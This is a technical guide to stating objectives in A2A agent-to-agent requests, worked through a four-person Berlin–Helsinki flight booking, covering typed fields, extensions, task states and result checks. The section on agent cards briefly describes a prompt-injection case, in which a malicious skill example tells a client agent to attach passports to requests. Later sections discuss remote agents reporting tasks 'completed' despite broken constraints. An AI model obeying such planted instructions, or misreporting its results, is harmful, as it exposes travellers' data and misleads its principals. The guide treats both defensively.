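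Their paper predates today's language models, which have learned a great deal of common sense from text. A travel agent built on a current model would probably know that four colleagues should not arrive on four different days, even if no field specifies it. Experiments are needed to determine how far a client agent can rely on this.

Typed fields may also draw attention away from whatever they leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on jobs where only some of the work can be measured. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Similarly, if client agents rate travel agents only on price, arrival time and fare type, the companies that run the travel agents have a reason to offer flights that leave at 05:00 and have two connections.

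### Norms and exceptions

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested requirements that users expect but never mention. They wrote 205 scenarios in four categories:

- **Unstated goals:** turning on "do not disturb" during a medical appointment may still require an exception for emergency contacts.
- **Irreversible harm:** deleting old documents to free up space should not include active projects or files without a backup.
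- **Privacy:** before forwarding a project's emails to a new vendor, the agent should remove internal comments about pricing.
- **Accessibility:** setting up video calls for someone with a vision impairment should include larger text and voice guidance.

An agent could discover each requirement by examining its simulated surroundings. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2-pro. The scenarios were also unusually hard because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any that all the leading models passed.

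*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu et al., 2026) tested more recent models on 110 ordinary office requests. In one, a manager asks for a meeting with an employee to start a formal improvement plan. The model can book the meeting but should not put the reason in a calendar that the whole company can see. Each model tried every task five times. GPT-6 Astra avoided harmful actions in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 managed this on 37.3% of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on only 9.1%.

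Li and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had acted unsafely in two out of three runs, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday work. They also count stopping to ask the user as safe, so a model can score well without finishing the work. Even so, the best current models still miss norms that most office workers would recognise.

A remote agent has less information than the agents in this benchmark, which could search the company's messages, calendars and documents for clues. The travel agent belongs to another company and sees only what the client agent sends. Even if the hearing is confidential, the travel agent may put "court hearing" in the subject line of an itinerary that it also sends to a hotel. The client agent can avoid this by describing the hearing as "a fixed appointment at 09:00 on 12 March", which still rules out the late flight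 but reveals much less.

Rules that the client agent does write down still have exceptions. Baum and colleagues describe an AI secretary that may decline unsolicited media requests, but not one from a journalist who is also a long-standing research collaborator of its employer. They argue that no fuller version of the original rule could have prevented such a case. This seems too strong for a single exception, since the employer can add it to the rule afterwards, but the amended rule won't cover the next unforeseen exception.

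Baum and colleagues therefore recommend that people write down the reasons and limits they can state, and revise them after seeing what the agent does, rather than trying to make the specification complete. They accept that the rules for a given domain might eventually stop changing. Flight booking is a good candidate, because most of its problems recur.

### Deciding who decides

Hart's work suggests an alternative to listing more circumstances. Hart and the economist Sanford Grossman realised that the critical question about an incomplete contract is who has the right to decide matters it doesn't cover, which they called the residual control right. If the power plant's owner buys the mine, the owner can order low-ash coal without having foreseen the problem when signing the contract.

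In the flight booking, the travel agent has this power in practice because it makes the reservation. The client agent can take some of it back with a single instruction to ask before booking anything that breaks a constraint. A typed field such as `ifNoOptionFits: "ask"` could carry this instruction, which would apply to all three flights in the example and to many others nobody has thought of.

It is harder for an agent to notice that it needs to ask a question. Baum and colleagues list several triggers for returning a decision to a human, including high stakes, uncertainty and novelty. Stakes are fairly easy to express in a typed field, for example as a rule to ask before spending more than €2,000. Novelty is difficult to express this way because the agent has to recognise that a case is unusual, and an unusual request can still satisfy every field. If one of the four travellers is 15 years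 old, for instance, the airline may require a form from a parent, even though the price, time and fare type are all acceptable.

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically about them. They say that current AI systems comply with nearly any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, and they want agents to challenge requests that are permissible but ambiguous.

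An agent that asks about every seat saves the client agent little work, and a cheap fare may disappear while it waits for an answer. The client agent can reduce the number of questions by explaining what it is trying to achieve.

### Commander's intent

Armies have long expected commanders to communicate the purpose of an order deliberately. The US Army's doctrine on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines the commander's intent as a clear and concise statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at its end. It should let subordinates act without further orders, even when the plan fails.

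The doctrine traces this approach to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. Moltke thought no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force, so commanders on the spot needed the authority to decide. An incomplete contract has the same weakness as a plan, and knowing the intent behind it helps people act sensibly when events go beyond its terms.

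Under the doctrine, a statement of intent should explain why the operation is taking place and rarely exceed a brief paragraph. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Commanders should write it themselves and, if possible, deliver it in person so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear.

A commander can check whether a subordinate has understood the purpose of an order by asking for a plan. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph E. Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked for his plan. Sherman replied with the plan and a promise to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. In the instructions as the doctrine quotes them, Grant mentioned the armies working together but did not explicitly ask for this, so the reply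 was good evidence that Sherman had understood the reason for the attack.

For the flight booking, the intent could be: "All four must be at a fixed appointment in Helsinki at 09:00 on 12 March, rested and at reasonable cost. The appointment may be postponed, in which case we want our money back." The travel agent could reply that it will look first for refundable flights on 11 March and rule out any that land on the morning of the 12th. Repeating the three constraints word for word would be much weaker evidence that it understood.

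The analogy has limits, because soldiers share years of training and a professional vocabulary. The US Army tells commanders to leave standard procedure and common knowledge out of their orders. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent hasn't learned its employer's priorities through years on the job, and that talking to it may not reliably correct a misunderstanding. A client agent therefore has to state more than a commander would.

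Unlike the travel agent, soldiers may also depart from an order to achieve its purpose. The agent should use the purpose to choose what to propose, while still obeying the price cap and the ban on unapproved payments. The army similarly keeps tight control over operations that need close coordination, such as the landing phase of an air assault, and allows more freedom elsewhere.

Researchers have started to apply the idea to machines. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes that a commander give autonomous military systems a purpose and bounded objectives, and leave the execution to them. Its example is a fictional mission, so it does not show that current systems would interpret the purpose correctly.

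*A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) formally represents commander's intent as a set of goals and constraints. It has no separate element for the purpose, so it may lose what makes the military version useful. The project had people state their strategy in everyday language for software to translate, partly because structured interfaces can become too complicated for people to want to use.

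### One field name, several meanings

A field can also name part of the objective without conveying it. Two agents can both accept `refundable: true` but interpret it differently. The table shows how much the company would get back under four plausible interpretations if it cancelled the over-budget flight on 10 March.

| Reading of "refundable" | Cash returned |
|---|---|
| Full refund to the company's card | €2,460 |
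| Refund minus a fee of €75 per ticket | €2,160 |
| Voucher for a future flight | €0 |
| Full refund until seven days before departure | €0 |

The value is valid in every row. If the client agent is using the first reading and the airline offers only vouchers, the company could pay €300 more than the non-refundable flight costs and get no cash back.

Yuan and colleagues point out that a schema for a booking tool can define the format of each input but can't guarantee that both sides agree on what a flight booking includes. They credit A2A with explicit support for clarifying requests and sharing context, more than most protocols in their survey offer, but only partial support for verifying meaning.

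They also say that a properly checkable request would contain the desired final state, what the agent may read or change, the conditions before and after each step, and the evidence of success. For "refundable", this could mean separate fields for the refund's method, fee and deadline, with the airline's fare rules as evidence. That would distinguish all four readings in the table.

But each new field needs its own definition. A refund deadline, for example, could depend on the departure of the first flight or of each flight separately. Having to define every term in advance helped hold back the older agent languages. At some point it's easier for the travel agent to state its interpretation in a sentence, such as "money back to your card, minus €75 per ticket", and let the client agent correct it.

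### Forms that look complete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It specifies the product, quantity, date and price, so it looks complete. But the parties probably don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

A request with every field filled in can give the same false assurance. A finance officer who sees a valid price, arrival time and fare type may assume that the travel agent has everything it needs. But a validator only checks the request against the schema, so it can't detect that the schema has no place for the hearing. Default values make this worse, because if software enters `refundable: false` whenever the client agent leaves the field empty, it looks as if somebody chose a non-refundable fare. Baum and colleagues also discuss the risk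 that setting an agent's limits in advance creates an illusion of control.

Defenders of typed fields can reasonably reply that gaps are harder to notice in prose. A well-written paragraph about the Helsinki trip can omit the finance approval and still look complete, but an empty `approvalRequiredFrom` field is easy to see, and software can block the request until somebody fills it in. A fixed field is therefore safer than the writer's memory for anything the form's designer anticipated.

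A form can also include a free-text field for stating the purpose. Similarly, US Army orders follow a standard five-paragraph format, and commanders state their intent within it in whatever way suits the situation. Under Army doctrine, each task in an order should also include a "why" along with who, what, when and where.

Some commercial contracts combine precise terms with general principles in a similar way. Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, propose writing principles such as loyalty and equity into a formal contract, to apply when something happens that it doesn't cover. In one of their examples, a health authority pays a group of doctors a fixed budget to look after hospital patients. If family doctors stop treating their own patients in hospital, the group's workload rises, and the contract doesn't specify who should bear the cost.

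In Frydlinger and Hart's model, each side gives some weight to the other's interests when it decides what would be fair. Writing the principles into the contract increases this weight, so the two sides' views of a fair outcome move closer together and resentment does less harm. Frydlinger and Hart assume this increase, based on the idea that most people want to follow social norms, and support it with real contracts, including some that Frydlinger helped to develop. An AI agent may not respond to a promise of loyalty as a person would, so a concrete purpose such as the hearing is probably more useful to it than a general principle.

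Software can check that a required purpose field contains text, but not that the text is useful. "Business travel" would pass the check but leave the travel agent unable to rule out the late flight.

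## Writing the objective into an A2A request

An A2A request is safest when it states the whole objective in a text part and repeats, in a structured data part, the limits that software can check. Metadata suits only values that the remote agent can miss without harming the task. An extension can give the structured data an agreed meaning, but only if the remote agent supports it, so the client agent should first check the remote agent's card for that support.

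### What the agent card reveals

The card lists the media types the agent accepts, such as `text/plain` for ordinary text and `application/json` for structured data. Each skill can have its own list. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines an error for requests that contain an unsupported type. If the travel agent's card lists only `text/plain`, the client agent should write the whole Helsinki request as text.

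If the card lists `application/json`, the client agent can send structured data, but the card doesn't specify which fields the travel agent accepts, because skills have no input schema. In the specification's sample card, for a route planner, one skill has an example request that is a JSON object with an origin, a destination and the preference `avoid_ferries`. A client agent could copy this structure, but the card doesn't specify whether `avoid_tolls` also works. Another skill draws maps and accepts only JSON, yet both of its example requests are English sentences.

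Ghumare says a skill's examples are closer to product copy than documentation, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. The client agent's model also processes the card's text, so a malicious example could contain an instruction to attach the travellers' passports to every request. The client agent should learn formats from the card without following instructions in it.

Some developers have tried to fill the gap. PraisonAI's *A2AAgentSkill* adds an optional input schema to each skill, but software that follows the core specification will probably ignore it. In *Structured Data Schema Interaction Protocol for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Zhou and Peng (2026) propose that the client agent fetch a schema from the remote agent before it writes the request. Each field in the schema has a type, a description for a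 language model to read, and a flag that shows whether the field is required.

The draft's example schema is for flight bookings, but it fits the Helsinki request badly. It has fields for the origin, destination, departure date, cabin class and number of passengers. The departure date is required, although the company cares only about the arrival. The price cap, arrival time, refund rule and finance approval would all have to go in a free-text field called `other`. The draft requires the remote agent to accept a request that uses `other`, even if the contents are outside its schema, so acceptance doesn't show that the travel agent can apply the price cap.

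Without a schema, the client agent can read the documentation, if the card links to any, or ask the travel agent which fields it supports. The reliability of the travel agent's answer depends on the model that writes it.

### Choosing a place for each part

A request has three places for the objective. They differ most in what happens when the remote agent ignores them.

| Place | Who reads it | What the core protocol checks | If the remote agent ignores it |
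|---|---|---|---|
| Text part | The language model | That it is a string | The agent has no request to work on, so the failure is usually obvious |
| Data part | The developer's code, the model, or both | That it is valid JSON | The limits disappear unless the text repeats them |
| Metadata | Code written for that particular entry | That it is a set of named values | The values disappear, usually without an error |

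An extension defines what the values in a data part or in metadata mean, and it can require software to check them, but it is not itself a fourth place to write the objective.

For the six parts of the objective, a sensible division looks like this:

| Part of the objective | In the text | In the structured data |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The full goal | Airports and number of passengers |
| Constraints | All of them, in explicit wording | Price cap, arrival time and refund terms |
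| Success criteria | The evidence that the client agent wants | Nothing; accepted file formats go in the request's `configuration` |
| Priorities | What to prefer, and what to do if nothing fits | Simple rules such as "ask" |
| Purpose | One or two sentences | Nothing |
| Limits of authority | An explicit ban on paying before approval | The condition for payment |

Purpose and priorities belong in the text because the travel agent's model has to weigh them. The payment ban should appear in both places, because the model decides when to attempt a payment and the company's software may be able to block it.

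Metadata is a poor place for any of these, but it could hold a cost centre number, which the travel company's billing software can copy onto the invoice. If the software ignores the number, the client agent's company has to sort the invoice by hand, but the travellers still get the right flight.

### How structured data reaches the model

A data part often reaches the remote agent's model as text in its prompt. The A2A code in Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, turns each data part into JSON text with the label "[Structured Data]" in front, as documented in *strands.multiagent.a2a.executor*. The model can still misinterpret `"maxTotal": 2400` as a price per person.

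The code, written for A2A's older message format, can also drop a limit before it reaches the model. If it cannot convert a data part, it writes the error to its own log and continues with the rest of the message. It does not pass metadata to the model. When the client agent links to a file, such as the company's travel policy, the model receives the address but not the document.

Aion's server also converts data parts to JSON text, but it keeps the original message available to the developer's code. That code could compare each fare with the cap before booking, regardless of how the model interpreted the message.

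An agent may also never receive the data part. Ghumare's example of a complete A2A server passes only the message's text to the agent. The example is a "hello world" program, but developers often start from such samples. A travel agent built this way would not receive a price cap that appeared only in structured data.

### How an extension works

Anyone can publish an extension. Its specification should give the extension's URI (a unique identifier that looks like a web address), the fields it defines and the rules for using them. According to the A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A*, an extension cannot add a field to a core structure such as the task object. It must put new values in metadata or require data parts to follow a particular schema.

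Suppose several travel companies publish an extension called `travel-limits`. The client agent would use it in five steps:

1. **Read the definitions.** The extension's specification might define `maxTotal` as the price for all passengers, including luggage and fees.
2. **Check the card.** A travel agent that supports the extension declares it there, as in the example below.
3. **Activate the extension.** Extensions are off by default. The client agent turns this one on by putting its URI in the `A2A-Extensions` header of the request.
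4. **Send the values.** The message lists the URI in its `extensions` field and includes the values in the place that the extension defines.
5. **Check the response.** The travel agent should return the same header with the URIs of the extensions it activated.

```json
"extensions": [{
  "uri": "https://example.com/ext/travel-limits/v1",
  "description": "Checks price, arrival and refund limits",
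  "required": false
}]
```

The header appears as `X-A2A-Extensions` in the documentation for ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents, and A2UI, an extension for user interfaces, but it has a different name in the version 1.0 specification. A travel agent that looks only for the version 1.0 name could miss an activation sent under the other one.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* illustrates typed metadata with a location extension. A client asks for restaurants "near me" and attaches its latitude, longitude, accuracy and a timestamp under the extension's URI. The URI identifies which definitions apply and prevents confusion with another developer's `accuracy` field. The core protocol doesn't check the values, so the software that implements the extension has to check them.

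Version 0.1 of the A2A extension for the payment protocol AP2 includes a working example. A shopper's request is a data part that combines a sentence, "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", with typed values, including `required_refundability: true` and an expiry time. The Helsinki booking could use the refund field as it is. But the example has no price limit, and neither the sentence nor the fields specify the shoe size.

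AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is stricter about new constraints, requiring each to have a unique type, a schema and an evaluation algorithm. The algorithm is the most useful for a travel extension, because it would determine whether a luggage fee counts towards €2,400. Merchants and the companies that provide payment credentials must check the constraints in ordinary code, so the checks don't depend on a language model's interpretation.

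General-purpose extensions for objectives are harder to find. The four examples in A2A Protocol's guide cover personal context, timestamps, activity traces and routing. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a closer example, an extension from the company Identity Machines that can check a task's purpose and budget before an agent accepts it.

### Insisting on an extension

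The `required` flag on the agent card means that the client agent has to activate the extension. If the travel agent marks `travel-limits` as required, it must reject any request that doesn't activate the extension. AP2 recommends this setting for merchants so that every customer's agent can pay in the same way.

The client agent has no such flag. Stephens and colleagues say that extensions let clients add requirements that remote agents should support, but an agent may ignore an extension it doesn't support and carry on with the request. If the client agent asks for version 2 of an extension and the travel agent supports only version 1, the travel agent must not fall back to version 1. It should proceed without the extension, so none of the limits would apply.

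By contrast, an extension in the Universal Commerce Protocol becomes active only if both sides list it, according to UCP's documentation. An A2A client agent can get a similar result by refusing to continue until it has enough evidence of support:

1. **Filter by card.** The client agent considers only travel agents that declare the exact URI, including the version. a2a-testbed's *Extension Manifest Convention* proposes a file against which anyone could validate such a declaration. A valid declaration still doesn't prove that the agent applies the limits.
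2. **Ask for a quote first.** The client agent activates the extension in a request for prices, with an explicit ban on booking. It then checks whether the response header lists the URI. Doing this on the booking request would be too late, because the travel agent may have bought the tickets before it responds.
3. **Stop if the URI is missing.** The specification recommends the response header but doesn't require it, so this rule will exclude some agents that do support the extension. Losing a possible supplier is cheaper than losing the price cap.
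4. **Try an impossible limit.** If the client agent asks for four seats at a maximum total of €1 and receives an offer for €2,100, the travel agent isn't applying the cap.
5. **Keep control of the payment.** The client agent releases a payment credential only after it has compared the offer with its own copy of the limits.

The fifth measure protects the company even if the travel agent ignores the extension, as long as that agent has no other way to charge the company. The other measures mainly help the client agent avoid wasted work.

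Checking the response also helps catch changes made by software between the two agents. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes a gateway that can reject incoming requests that lack a particular extension URI, which helps the remote agent's operator enforce a requirement. It can also remove chosen extensions in either direction. If a gateway removed `travel-limits` from a request, the travel agent might not receive the client agent's request to use it.

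### The booking request in two versions

The first version consists of a single text part:

```text
Book four seats from Berlin (BER) to Helsinki (HEL).

Requirements:
- Land by 18:00 Helsinki time on 11 March 2027.
- The total for all four, including luggage and fees,
  is at most €2,400.
- Every fare is refundable in cash until departure.

You may search for flights and hold seats. Do not pay until
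we confirm that finance has approved.

All four have a fixed appointment in Helsinki at 09:00 on
12 March. It may be postponed.

If several options meet the requirements, prefer a direct
flight. If none does, propose the closest alternatives and
ask before booking.

Return the itinerary and the airline's fare rules.
```

This version already fixes several problems with the original request by giving a time zone, defining the total and the refund, and specifying what to do if no flight fits. The preference for a direct flight is new, and the client agent would have to get it from the company instead of inventing it.

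The second version keeps this text, adds a sentence about disagreements and repeats the checkable limits as data. The ellipsis stands for the rest of the text above.

```http
POST /message:send HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
A2A-Extensions: https://example.com/ext/travel-limits/v1

{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "extensions": ["https://example.com/ext/travel-limits/v1"],
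    "parts": [
      {
        "text": "Book four seats from Berlin (BER) to Helsinki (HEL). … If this text and the data disagree, ask before booking."
      },
      {
        "mediaType": "application/json",
        "data": {
          "travelLimits": {
            "from": "BER",
            "to": "HEL",
            "passengers": 4,
            "arriveBy": "2027-03-11T18:00:00+02:00",
            "maxTotal": 2400,
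            "currency": "EUR",
            "refund": "cash-until-departure",
            "payOnlyAfter": "finance-approval",
            "ifNoOptionFits": "ask"
          }
        }
      }
    ],
    "metadata": {"costCentre": "4410"}
  },
  "configuration": {
    "acceptedOutputModes": ["application/pdf"],
    "returnImmediately": true
  }
}
```

The table compares what software can catch without using a language model to read the text. It assumes the extension requires every field under `travelLimits`.

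| Problem | Plain text | Text plus data |
|---|---|---|
| The client agent forgets the price cap | No | Yes, because the field is missing |
| The client agent writes "cheap" as the cap | No | Yes, because the value is not a number |
| The arrival time has no time zone | No | Yes, if the extension requires one |
| The travel agent offers seats for €9,600 | No | Yes, by comparing the offer with the cap |
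| The travel agent tries to pay too early | No | Yes, if the payment software reads the condition |
| The client agent types 24000 instead of 2400 | No | No, unless the extension sets an upper limit |
| A replacement flight lands after the appointment | No | Yes, but only because it also misses the 18:00 limit |

The client agent's software can run the first three checks before sending anything and compare the €9,600 offer with the cap when the offer arrives. Structured data is therefore worth writing even if the travel agent ignores it. Only the check on early payment depends on whichever system makes the payment.

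### When the text and the data disagree

If a request repeats a limit in both text and data, the two copies may differ. If the text has €2,400 and the data has 24000, a program that reads the data will approve a fare of €9,600, while a model that reads the text should refuse it. The core A2A specification has no rule for which part of a message prevails, so the result depends on how the travel company built its agent.

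In a photo-editing example in Zhou and Peng's draft, the user wants bigger eyes, but the resulting request contradicts itself. It sets `eye_enlargement` to false and also has "increase eye size proportionally" in the `other` field. One editing service could leave the eyes alone and another could enlarge them, each following part of the request. The draft's four rules for `other` don't settle which service is right.

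When the text and data in a request conflict, the simplest rule for software is that the data takes precedence, and a program that never reads the text will follow the data anyway. But the original request had to be converted into data, often by a language model, and that step may have introduced a mistake. If the text takes precedence instead, a program could keep enforcing the wrong number from the data while the model follows the right one from the text.

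For a booking, the better rule is to let neither prevail and have the travel agent ask before it does anything hard to undo. In the meantime, it can search for flights using the stricter limit where there is one, such as €2,400 rather than €24,000. A conflict over the city has to wait for an answer, because neither Helsinki nor Stockholm is stricter.

This rule works only if something compares the two parts. A model that receives both may notice the difference, but ordinary code can't compare a number with a sentence. The client agent should therefore prevent conflicts before sending. Its software can insert the limits from the data into a fixed sentence, such as "The total for all four is at most €[maxTotal]". The two copies will then match, though both will be wrong if the value is wrong. To catch that error, the client agent has to compare the request with what the company asked for.

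The text may also contain preferences that look like conflicts. "Ideally under €2,000" is compatible with a cap of €2,400, and the travel agent shouldn't stop to ask about it. Labels such as "requirements" and "prefer" make it easier to tell requirements from preferences.

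## Following the task and judging the result

A2A's task states show the client agent whether the remote agent is working, waiting or finished, but not whether the work meets the objective. The remote agent itself reports a task as "completed", so the client agent has to compare the result with its request. The protocol has no place to record the outcome of that comparison.

### The states in order

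Ghumare classes two of the nine states as active, two as interrupted and four as terminal. The ninth, "unspecified", means the state is unknown. The table lists the other eight roughly in the order a client agent could encounter them.

| State | What the client agent learns | What remains open about the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the request | Whether it can use every part of the request |
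| Working | The work has begun | How the agent has interpreted the request |
| Input required | The agent needs an answer | Whether it has noticed every gap |
| Authentication required | The agent needs a credential or an approval | Whether the action it wants to take fits the request |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task | Often the reason |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | Which parts of the work are done |
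| Canceled | The task ended before completion | What the agent had already done |
| Completed | The agent considers its work successful | Whether the result meets the constraints |

The client agent can follow these changes by asking repeatedly, keeping a connection open, or registering a web address for notifications. A status notification contains the new state but not the artifacts, so a client agent that receives "completed" may still have to fetch the tickets.

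### Questions and approvals

The "input required" state lets the client agent clarify an ambiguous goal before it leads to a wrong booking. The travel agent might ask whether €2,400 covers all four passengers, and the client agent can answer within the same task. *A2A protocol: Demystifying Tasks vs Messages* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the example of a user who requests both a flight and a hotel. The booking agent's question "How many travellers?" arrives as part of the flight task, so the user knows which booking it concerns.

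An agent's questions are also evidence of how it has interpreted the task. If the travel agent asks whether a voucher counts as a refund, it has evidently read the refund requirement. Silence is much weaker evidence, because an agent that has wrongly assumed €2,400 per person has no reason to ask.

Because the Helsinki request set `returnImmediately` to true, the client agent has to watch for questions itself. If it checks only once a day, a held fare may expire before it answers. The status has no field for how long the agent can wait.

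An agent can ask a question without the task entering this state. Ghumare's sample server publishes whatever the agent returns as an artifact and sets the task to "completed" with the message "Done!". If the agent returned "Which airport in Berlin?", the client agent would receive that question as the only result of a completed task. It couldn't answer within that task, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an error when a client sends a message to a task in a terminal state.

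The specification's examples of the "authentication required" state include human approval before a destructive action, so the state suits the finance approval. The travel agent could hold four seats, switch the task to this state and ask for permission to pay €2,280. The agent has to explain what it needs in a status message, unless the two agents have already agreed on the details. The client agent can approve, refuse or correct the request.

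The company hasn't paid yet, so this is the best moment to compare the offer with the objective. The check has to come before finance releases the payment credential, because once the travel agent has the credential, it may continue without waiting for another message.

### Refusal and failure

"Rejected" means that the remote agent decided not to perform the task, while "failed" means that the task ended with an error. If the travel agent rejects the booking because it doesn't sell refundable fares, the client agent should change the request or try another company, since sending the same request again is pointless. If the booking failed because the airline's system was down, a retry may work.

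A task's state alone doesn't give the reason for it. A2A requires an explanation when an agent asks for authorisation, but the status message is optional when a task is rejected or fails. An agent can also reject a task after starting it, so the client agent shouldn't assume that a rejected task had no effect. For example, a travel agent may have put seats on hold before rejecting a booking.

It is also unclear which state applies when no flight meets every constraint. The travel agent could reject the task because it can't proceed, or mark it "completed" and return a list of alternatives. For the Helsinki request, "input required" is the right choice, since the client agent told the travel agent to offer the closest alternatives and ask before booking anything.

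### A completed booking that arrives too late

Suppose finance approves the price, the travel agent pays, and the client agent receives this task. The client agent has added `application/json` to the formats it accepts so that its software can read the itinerary.

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-81",
    "contextId": "ctx-19",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED",
      "timestamp": "2027-03-03T15:40:00.000Z"
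    },
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "art-1",
      "name": "itinerary",
      "parts": [{
        "mediaType": "application/json",
        "data": {
          "bookingReference": "FY1234",
          "from": "BER",
          "to": "HEL",
          "passengers": 4,
          "arrival": "2027-03-11T21:00:00+02:00",
          "total": 2280,
          "currency": "EUR"
        }
      }]
    }]
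  }
}
```

The flight lands three hours after the deadline, but the task is still valid under A2A. The travel agent may have overlooked the 18:00 limit, or it may have reasoned that 21:00 is early enough for a hearing the next morning. The task's state is the same in both cases, because A2A has no separate state for a task that reaches its goal but breaks a constraint.

It also has no state for partial success. If the travel agent could book only three of the four seats, it would have to choose between "completed" and "failed", and both would be misleading. According to a reply under Agarwal's post, each client message should count as one goal, possibly with an artifact for each sub-goal, but the specification doesn't explicitly cover how agents track sub-goals.

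The client agent also can't mark the result as accepted or refused. Even if it objects to the late arrival, the original task stays "completed" permanently. Anyone who later judged the travel agent by its share of completed tasks would count this booking as a success.

Tomašev and colleagues treat an outcome as provisional until somebody verifies it. They describe a signed receipt in which one agent certifies that another has completed a task to a given specification. Such a receipt would record acceptance, but it would be separate from the A2A task.

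More states would help with some of this. The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) keeps A2A's states and adds five: queued, awaiting approval, delegated, retrying and timed out. The client agent could then tell a booking waiting for finance from one waiting for a password. But none of the new states covers acceptance, partial success or a broken constraint.

### What an artifact contains

Each artifact, such as a ticket or an itinerary, has six fields.

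| Field | Required | What it holds | In the flight booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `artifactId` | Yes | An identifier that is unique within the task | `art-1` |
| `name` | No | A readable name | `itinerary` |
| `description` | No | A readable description | "Flights for four passengers" |
| `parts` | Yes | The content, as text, files or structured data | PDF tickets and the itinerary data |
| `metadata` | No | Named values of any kind | The time of the fare search |
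| `extensions` | No | The URIs of extensions that the artifact uses | `travel-limits`, if both agents support it |

Results belong in artifacts because messages may be lost, while the client agent can fetch artifacts from the task later. When the client agent lists tasks, it has to request artifacts explicitly because the server omits them by default.

A long artifact can arrive in pieces. Each update can specify whether to append its content to what came earlier and whether it is the last piece. A client agent that checks the artifact before the last piece arrives might find only two passengers and wrongly conclude that the travel agent left out the others.

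No field links an artifact to the criterion it satisfies. The Helsinki request asked for an itinerary and the airline's fare rules, but `task-81` contains only the itinerary. The protocol doesn't mark the fare rules as missing, and the client agent will notice only if it compares the artifacts with its own list. Agarwal's sample booking agent returns a single artifact, the booking reference "PNR: FY1234", with no price, arrival time or fare type, and the code then marks the task as completed.

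An extension could add the missing link between a constraint and the evidence that it was met. In one of the specification's examples, an artifact's metadata lists the source and relevant passage for a statement about global temperatures. A travel extension could similarly pair "refundable" with a paragraph of the fare rules. This would make the evidence easier to find, but the travel agent would still be the one claiming that the paragraph is sufficient.

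### Successive versions

If the client agent wants an earlier flight, it has to start a new task, because a completed task cannot restart. *Life of a Task* recommends sending the new message in the same context with a reference to the old task. In its example, a client asks for a picture of a sailboat and then, in a new task, for a red version. The second picture has the same name as the first but a new artifact identifier.

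A2A doesn't give artifacts version numbers or link a new version to the one it replaces. The documentation leaves this to the client because the client decides which results are acceptable. This is sensible, since the newest version isn't always the one to keep. The client agent might accept the second itinerary, ask for something cheaper and then refuse the third. It can keep a simple record:

| Version | Task | Artifact | Arrival | Verdict |
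|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `task-81` | `art-1` | 21:00 | Refused because it is too late |
| 2 | `task-82` | `art-4` | 16:30 | Accepted |
| 3 | `task-83` | `art-2` | 17:50, with two connections | Refused; version 2 stands |

The remote agent should keep an artifact's name the same across versions so that the versions are easier to match. Because the versions share a name, the client agent should give the exact artifact identifier when it asks for a change. Otherwise the travel agent may infer which itinerary the client means, or ask.

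Changing a flight booking needs more care than changing a picture because a new itinerary doesn't cancel the old tickets. If the travel agent books the 16:30 flight without cancelling them, the company may have paid for eight seats. The client agent's record should therefore also show which bookings still exist.

Another risk comes from tasks that depend on each other. *Life of a Task* gives the example of booking a flight to Helsinki and then a hotel based on that flight, and notes that clients can create a dependent task as soon as the earlier one is complete. It's safer to wait until the flight has also passed the client agent's checks, because any mistakes in it may otherwise carry over to the hotel booking.

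### Checking the result against each constraint

Proposals to add verification fields to A2A exist, but with the core protocol the client agent has to organise the checks itself. The following procedure suits the flight booking and most other tasks with a few clear constraints:

1. **Set the tests before the work starts.** The client agent keeps its own copy of every constraint and of the evidence it will accept. *DelegateEval* (2026), which evaluates platforms for delegated services, likewise recommends considering in advance how to demonstrate that a task is complete.
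2. **Collect the whole result.** It fetches every artifact, waits for the last piece of each, and notes anything that it requested but didn't receive.
3. **Get evidence from elsewhere.** It uses the booking reference to look up the flight in the airline's own system.
4. **Run the code checks.** Each check should return "met", "broken" or "unknown".
5. **Send only the remaining questions to a model or a person.** "Do these rules promise a cash refund until departure?" is a better question than "Is this booking acceptable?"
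6. **Look for actions that nobody requested.** The travel agent might have added insurance or booked a hotel.
7. **Decide.** The client agent accepts the result only if every constraint is met. It treats "unknown" as a reason to wait or investigate.

The table shows the results of the procedure for the completed booking, assuming that the airline's record matches the itinerary and that the price includes all luggage and fees.

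| Part of the objective | Evidence | Code or judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four seats, Berlin to Helsinki | Airline's booking record | Code | Met |
| Arrival by 18:00 on 11 March | Airline's booking record | Code | Broken, by three hours |
| At most €2,400 in total | Itemised receipt | Code | Met, at €2,280 |
| Cash refund until departure | Airline's fare rules | Code for a known fare type; otherwise judgment | Unknown, because the rules are missing |
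| No payment before approval | Company's own approval and payment records | Code | Met |
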